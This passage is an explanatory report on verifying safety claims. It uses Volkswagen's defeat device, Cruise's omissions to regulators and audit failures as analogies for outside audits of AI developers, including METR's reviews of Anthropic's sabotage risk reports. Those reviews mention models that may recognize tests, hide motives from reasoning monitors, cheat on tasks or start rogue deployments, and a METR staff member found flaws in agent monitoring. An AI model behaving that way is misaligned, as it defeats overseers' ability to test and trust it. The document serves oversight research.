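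Thompson, Carder and colleagues measured emissions from three diesel cars on five routes in California, including city streets, a highway and a mountain road, and drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). CARB tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. The table shows the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs and help to form smog. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

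| | Laboratory, compared with the limit | Road, compared with the limit | Road, compared with the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | Half | 15 to 35 times | About 30 to 70 times |
| Car B | 0.4 times | 5 to 20 times | About 14 to 54 times |
| Car C | Not tested | At or below, except about 10 times in the hills | |

Real driving is harder on an engine than a laboratory test, so it should raise emissions somewhat. But the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, because cold starts raise them. The team had also scanned the cars for faults and found none. Car C used the same kind of NOx control as Car B and met the limit on most routes, so the technology could work. Car B itself met the limit at a steady speed on flat highway, although it averaged six times the limit over the long drive.

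Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or allege cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. The university later identified the two worst as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

### How regulators got an admission

The WVU report appeared in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to cheating for another 16 months. According to the EPA's notice, the company blamed the high emissions on technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about half a million cars for a software update. CARB tested updated cars, found that their emissions on the road were still too high, and told Volkswagen that its explanations did not account for the results.

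The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the difference. In September 2015 it admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The public notice that followed covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

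About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The road tests had shown that something was wrong, but it took a regulator with the power to keep new cars off the market to establish whether the cause was fraud or bad engineering.

### Testing on the road

Regulators responded by making tests harder to predict. The EPA told all carmakers it was adding tests for *defeat devices*, the legal term for software like Volkswagen's, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. An EPA official said the agency would not tell the companies what the new tests were.

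Almost a year before the scandal broke, the ICCT (2014) reported that a European working group was already preparing road tests for *type approval*, the certificate that a new model needs. Since 2017, new models have had to complete a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns and countryside and on motorways, with portable instruments on board. At first, diesels could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road. The EU later cut this to 1.1 times, which allows for little more than measurement error.

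No two of these drives are the same, so a stored curve would be of little use. A manufacturer can still design for the test, because the rules limit temperature, altitude and driving style. But the conditions are now much closer to everyday driving, and roadside measurements suggest that diesels approved under the new test emit far less NOx than the previous generation. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each faulty one. An AI model that may be able to tell when it is being tested poses a similar problem, but outsiders cannot test a gated model in everyday use.

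### What Cruise showed its regulators

California releases self-driving cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test with a safety driver, then test with nobody at the wheel, and then offer a service to the public. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, had passed every stage by August 2023, when the CPUC allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day.

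On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The driver of the Nissan fled. This was the first time Cruise's cars had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving.

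The most detailed account of what happened next is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) made public. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people, and found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The company showed journalists a video that ended before its own car hit the woman.

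By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging. Cruise met several regulators that day. It planned to show them a 45-second video of the whole crash and let the video "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. At the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an employee paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. At the DMV meeting, a poor internet connection interrupted the video. DMV officials later insisted that the footage they saw had ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which version Cruise had played.

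That afternoon, Cruise showed the complete video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, and this time the connection worked. An official soon asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two Cruise employees who were seeing the video for the first time also noticed the movement immediately. Relying on the video could therefore inform a regulator only if it played properly and the officials watched closely. Telling them that the car had moved with the woman underneath it would have removed that uncertainty.

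Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which the internet connection can't explain. NHTSA required Cruise to describe, within one day, what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the final version did not mention it either. An update ten days after the crash reported no new information. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

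### How the omission came out

NHTSA discovered that Cruise's first report had omitted the dragging when the agency watched a video it had requested. According to the NHTSA consent order, Cruise sent the video before filing the report, so the agency already had the missing information when the report arrived. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behavior and the company's failure to disclose it.

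The evidence about what Cruise told the CPUC was less clear. Cruise's representative remembered offering to show the video during a phone call on October 3. In a declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the analyst who took the call stated that the representative had neither offered it nor disclosed that the car had moved again. Some internal Cruise messages support the representative's version. On October 19, Cruise sent the commission the full video with a written answer that described the pullover but not the dragging.

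Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is disputed. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But two people told Quinn Emanuel that an employee who had been at the DMV meeting said Cruise was lucky the officials had not noticed. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

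The law firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's. The firm also did not interview any regulators. The report was still damaging to Cruise, and prosecutors later gave the company credit for publishing it. A client-paid investigation can reveal a great deal, but the main risks are that it will leave out questions or judge the client's motives too kindly.

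### Penalties and present rules

| Authority | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | October 2023 |
| CPUC | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | November 2024 |

Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms, which included a safety compliance program and annual reports. Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay more, and the final sum was $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, and Cruise paid the injured woman $8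 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a business on which GM spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. GM cited cost and competition, so the suspension was not the only cause. But for a company that needs permission to operate, a regulator's power to withdraw it is a much stronger reason to be candid than a fine of $7,500 a day.

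California adopted new rules in April 2026. A company must still test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Teamsters union has challenged the rules allowing driverless trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

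The minimum mileage can reveal only frequent problems. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the rule of three still allows for a crash rate as high as one every 17,000 miles. Cruise's fleet drove about a hundred times the minimum before it injured a pedestrian. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was about as low as that of human drivers. Most of the argument that a car is safe therefore has to come from the safety case, which the company writes.

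The new rules also give the DMV more to check after launch, because they expand collision reporting and require companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. This addresses a weakness in the old system. Cruise believed that the DMV form requiring a written description of a crash applied only to cars on a testing permit, and the car in the October crash had a deployment permit. On that reading, the company had to tell the DMV less about a crash once it had permission to deploy.

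California's DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or driving conditions, as well as suspend a permit. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Narrower restrictions like this may let a regulator act sooner than it would if its main option were to shut down a whole service.

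Since June 2025, federal rules have given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer require the ten-day update, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Companies report other crashes of self-driving cars monthly, according to NHTSA. More time might make the first report more accurate, but lack of time was not why Cruise left out the dragging. NHTSA found the omission because it had asked for the video, and a longer deadline is no substitute for requesting video.

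### Who pays the auditor?

In most industries, a company chooses and pays the auditor whose report is meant to spare the public from relying on the company's own account. An auditor who reports bad news may therefore lose the work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this conflict of interest matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat.

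The state already required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured what came out of the chimneys and drains and sent a report to the state regulator. Duflo and colleagues left this system in place for about half the factories, chosen at random, and changed it for the rest.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not pick a lenient one.
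- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent institutions repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, without the auditors knowing in advance which ones. Researchers call these repeat visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also measured pollution at the factories still under the ordinary audit system. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

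The regulator learned almost nothing from those audits. Out of every 100 factories, 93 got a clean report, but at least 52 of those 93 (56%) were over the limit, compared with 59% of all factories.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more honestly under the new one. These auditors were responding to different incentives, so it is unlikely that the reform worked simply by attracting more honest people.

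Pollution from these factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average change that came mainly from the worst polluters. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme violations, which honest reports made visible.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together at the same factories, so it cannot show which of them led auditors to report truthfully. Back-checks alone might have been enough, or they might have failed while a factory could still dismiss an honest auditor. The bonus for accuracy was added a year later, so comparing the two years gives some evidence of its effect, but by then the auditors had also learned that the back-checks were real. Gujarat adopted random assignment more widely in 2015. The experiment gives good reason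 to expect some benefit from that change, but not necessarily the full effect of the package.

Sending more inspectors did much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reported that doubling inspections at randomly chosen factories in Gujarat hardly reduced pollution. The extra visits mostly found violations too small for the regulator to punish, because its staff had already been targeting the factories they suspected of the worst violations.

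Back-checks work well for chimney readings because a second person can repeat the measurement a few days later. They work less well for judgments, such as whether a company's accounts are fair or its safety culture is sound. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random does not require a repeatable measurement, but somebody has to run the pool of auditors and decide who is qualified to join it. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers and to observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on their clients.

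### Enron, Wirecard and inspections of auditors

Financial auditing has the longest experience with checks paid for by the company being checked. The American energy company Enron used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from working on Enron matters. The firm later shredded documents about Enron. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, which destroyed its business. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005.

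At the time, American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave the firm's quality controls a clean report a month after Enron's bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress replaced this arrangement for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fees on listed companies provide most of its funding. The board sets standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine firms or ban them from auditing listed companies.

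The same law barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also gave a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, the power to hire auditors. Congress added an inspector, but companies still pay their auditors. The law did not make the payment change that Duflo and colleagues later tested.

The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in June 2020 showed how little a respected auditor may check. The company had admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly in Asian bank accounts, probably did not exist. The audit firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY went at least three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Asking the bank directly is the audit equivalent of a back-check. The newspaper's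 journalists had reported suspicions for years, and Germany's financial regulator had responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of them. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023, long after investors had lost their money.

There is some evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their audit firms, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux to compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors could be inspected with those whose auditors could not. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), he found that auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*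 (2020) that share prices responded more strongly to a company's reported profits after its auditor became subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Neither study could compare the accounts with the truth, as the back-checks in Gujarat did for pollution, so both relied on indirect signs. The countries that admitted inspectors might also have differed from the others in ways that affected their audits. The published inspection reports seem less useful than the inspections. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that companies did not appear to use the reports to judge an audit firm's quality. One possible reason is that the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

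Inspectors still often find that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. This was true of 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board picks many audits because they are riskier, so the share among all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

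Audit firms can also game inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring former PCAOB employees who still had contacts there. KPMG staff then rechecked the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak after an employee raised concerns, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million.

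## What can outside auditors of AI companies see today?

A few outside organizations test frontier models before release, and some also read the developer's confidential documents. They usually have a few weeks, and the developer decides what they see and sometimes whether they may publish. With this access they have caught mistakes in developers' safety claims, but they can't rule out that a developer is hiding something. No audit that could rule this out is feasible yet.

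### Who tests unreleased models?

Governments do some of this testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the end of 2025, while CAISI in the United States had far less. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, sometimes with access to a model's written reasoning and to internal documents, and the developers fixed some of the problems they found. In 2026 AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and CAISI tested the safeguards on Fable 5. AISI publishes more of its findings than other government testers, but still a limited amount.

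Most private testers are small nonprofits. METR, with 21 to 50 staff, studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether they might escape human control. Apollo Research, with 15 to 20 staff, looks mainly for deception, and SecureBio covers biological risks. In June 2026 METR published a summary of the tests it had run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release.

Private testers rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and sometimes get only days. The developer may also cap the number of queries, update the model halfway through, or switch to a weaker version without notice when its servers are busy. Any of these can spoil the results.

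The tests can also be too easy. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The plausible range was 8.5 to 55 hours, so METR could not tell whether the model could handle about a day's work or more than a week's.

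Developers and testers usually negotiate each contract separately and keep the terms confidential, although OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. In December 2025, eight organizations, including METR and SecureBio, formed the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers who the evaluators are, what they examined, how the developer limited their access, and what they may publish. It also prohibits payment that depends on the result.

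OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's models. A rival has the expertise and no wish to flatter. But competing for the same customers could make each company too harsh, and expecting to be assessed in return could make it too lenient. Developers are also less likely to show their training methods to a rival than to any other auditor.

### What each kind of access can show

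Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The first three are cumulative, so an auditor with white-box access, the third kind, also has the first two. The claims in the table are illustrative.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | The model can write a working cyberattack | The model cannot write one |
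| Gray-box | A partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning | The model wrote nothing about cheating during these tests | The model never considered cheating |
| White-box | The weights, the architecture and all internal activity | Suppressing the model's internal signs of recognizing a test did not change its behavior | The developer has no riskier model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, logs, training data, source code and versions without safeguards | The developer ran the tests it described | The records are complete |

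Auditors can also interview staff to help check whether people follow the written rules. An employee can describe how the company really made a release decision, but may know nothing about a project in another department.

White-box access covers only the model. An auditor with all of Claude's weights would not have found the setting that turned off Anthropic's biology filter for contractors, though someone reading configuration records might have.

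Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might approve a developer's best-known product without examining a riskier internal model, or test a product whose settings change the following week. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

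### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level adds to the access and methods of the one before.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Still taken on trust | Ready when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions, written reasoning, a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, limited attacks on safeguards, some interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | Now |
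| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, safety records, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the one in use | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
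| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two assumed heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

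An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that the company followed its release rules. At AAL-3, the auditor could report that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even if a well-funded company tries to cheat, and an agreement between the United States and China might need that level of assurance.

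In December 2025, best practice reached only AAL-1. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, even the deepest private engagements had given auditors only API testing, some confidential documents, the models' written reasoning, model versions without refusal training, written assurances from the company and one staff interview. Some professions would not call that an audit. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

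AAL-3 and AAL-4 are much harder to reach because the auditor has to know that nothing is missing. Someone could carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick or switch off a safeguard in seconds, and the documents the company hands over might not show either act. To rule out a secret model, an auditor would need a reliable account of how the company used its computers. Companies often most want to protect the same information that would reassure the auditor.

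### METR's first review of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not negligible. Their argument depended heavily on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

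A small team at METR began work in August 2025 and read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage risk report, a draft of the company's internal review and samples of its test data. The team also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One was that Anthropic had not penalized the model for writing about deception or other misbehavior in its reasoning. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its reasoning without giving them up.

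Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests the company meant to mislead anyone, but its first answer was too confident, and readers who had only the published report would have had no reason to question it.

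METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what Anthropic employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers who had not seen the answers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much the computing power behind its models had grown, although the estimate affected METR's judgment of what Opus 4 could do.

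METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic was overconfident on two points. First, a model might be able to conceal a simple bad motive without writing anything down, so people monitoring its reasoning could miss it. Second, the model might recognize tests without writing that down either. METR thought neither problem made much difference for a model as limited as Opus 4.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant, and the final version listed 12, 3 of them significant. Anthropic had changed its report in response to some issues and answered others in private, so the public cannot see how every issue was settled. METR also told readers that Anthropic had marked every redaction and that the redactions were reasonable, which only someone with the full text could confirm.

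### What later reviews found

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but expressed more serious doubts about the evidence. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognize Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and that Anthropic had done too little to measure the effect. METR also knew of misbehavior that Anthropic's main assessment had missed, including cheating on METR's own tasks.

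Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human check found nothing more worrying in those tasks, which reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. The likely overstatement was good news about the model, but the problems made METR more inclined to suspect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other tests.

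METR's other main objection was to a staff survey, which was Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible. After Anthropic contacted them, four changed their answers and the fifth never directly answered the question.

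METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), examined the survey more closely after Anthropic had shared the questions. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed it even if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance. The survey also asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. The review also reports that Anthropic had counted the fifth employee's missing answer as a no.

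METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The earlier review of Opus 4.6 had also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. An auditor could not use that argument for a model that has never been released to the public.

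The review also lagged behind development. It appeared on May 8, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and METR stated that the review's conclusions did not apply to that model.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR partly addressed both problems by examining the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, whether or not they planned to release them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have started one that would withstand serious efforts to stop it.

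| METR's work | Confidential evidence | Period | Companies' control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sabotage review | Full report, internal review, written answers, one interview | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | Anthropic checked the text and changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review | Five redacted passages, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | February 11 to March 12, 2026 | Anthropic could veto it, and METR reworded one point |
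| Automated research review | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | March 6 to May 8, 2026 | Anthropic could veto it but removed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models with full written reasoning, facts about internal use and monitoring | February 16 to March 16, 2026 (assessment) | No company could veto it, but each could redact its own information or withdraw |

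Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR wants to limit companies to redactions in future. The right to withdraw may be a bigger problem, because a company could leave the Frontier Risk Report silently, for any reason. If a fifth company had seen worrying results and dropped out, readers would not know. METR also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, because its work depends on good relations with them. It stands by its conclusions, but the companies' full record probably looks somewhat worse than the published one.

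The Opus 4.6 review was closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 by the standard of Brundage and colleagues. It took about a month and relied on METR's own tests and Anthropic's written answers. AAL-2 calls for months of work, interviews in several departments and repeats of the developer's tests.

Some of METR's other work in 2026 went further into a company's operations. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. By December, METR had also published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October, and a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. Investigating an incident lets auditors examine what models did instead of relying on a developer's argument about what they might do.

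Outside review is still not routine, even at Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern it, can request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the newsletter writer thezvi (2026).

### Can auditors do better than this?

All of these engagements needed the developer's consent, so a company that expects a bad result can refuse, and an auditor who publishes one may not be invited back. METR is funded by donations, so it does not depend on audit fees as Gujarat's auditors did, but developers provide its access and computing credits.

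Brundage and colleagues reply that governments could require audits before buying AI systems for sensitive uses such as health and defense, and that insurers could offer better terms to audited companies. They acknowledge that these incentives might not be enough, because some developers sell little or nothing to such customers, and that the law may have to require audits. Companies could then no longer refuse, but unless the law also specified what access auditors must get, a developer could comply by allowing a few weeks of black-box testing.

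There may also be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and six developers have now promised the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, accrediting auditors, and pairing specialists with large accounting or security firms. They also recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small nonprofit might otherwise avoid the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. They think broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable. Many of them work for organizations that could benefit from a larger market, including METR, Apollo Research and Brundage's own AVERI, but those organizations also know better than most how hard it is to find qualified people.

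Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets, including to competitors that the same auditors examine. Under proposals borrowed from other industries, auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored computers, or divide the material so that no one person sees everything. According to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Such rules make it easier for companies to grant access, but they leave fewer colleagues able to spot an auditor's mistakes.

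Companies may also learn to satisfy an audit's checklist rather than reduce the risk. Brundage and colleagues want standards that set goals and let auditors choose their methods, change the scope when they find something unexpected, and attack safeguards creatively. However, that freedom makes audits harder to compare and gives companies more reason to look for a lenient auditor. A checklist can still be useful if someone questions the answers. METR learned about the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning only because it asked for details after Anthropic had filled in the form.

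## Can a claim be verified without revealing the system?

Auditors with complete access to a company could settle many of these doubts, but such access creates risks. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. Logs of what users typed contain personal data, and the transcript of a successful biology test may contain instructions for a weapon. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides' secrets, and that current arrangements protect the evaluator's especially badly.

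Researchers have tried to get around this conflict with cryptography, with special chips and with guarded rooms.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement could be, for example, that a hidden model gave a particular answer.

1. The developer *commits* to the weights by publishing a short string calculated from them. This resembles the hashes that Anthropic published for software flaws, but the calculation also includes random numbers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains why: compressed weights can take only a few values, so an auditor could otherwise guess a row of them and confirm the guess.
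2. The evaluator sends a question, and the model answers it.
3. A program called the prover turns the whole calculation into equations that hold only if the committed weights produced that answer, and combines them into polynomials.
4. The evaluator's software checks the polynomials at a random point instead of checking every equation.

One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the software picks from 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false calculation has at most a 10⁶/2¹²⁸ chance of passing, or about 3 in 10³³. The prover also adds random polynomials as a mask, so the values the evaluator sees reveal nothing about the weights.

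The evaluator can then grade the proven answers and calculate the model's score. A developer could also keep the answers secret by proving that they were graded correctly, though this takes more computation.

The newest large prototype is FlashProve, which Anthropic and several academic partners released in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). Committing to the weights was a one-time step that took 39 minutes. The prover then handled about 110 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The second column of figures below scales Pogorelec's numbers up to a test of 300 questions.

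| | One request of 1,024 tokens | 300 such requests |
|---|---|---|
| Making the proofs | 9 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Size of the proofs | 19 MB | 5.6 GB |
| Checking the proofs | 17 seconds | 85 minutes |

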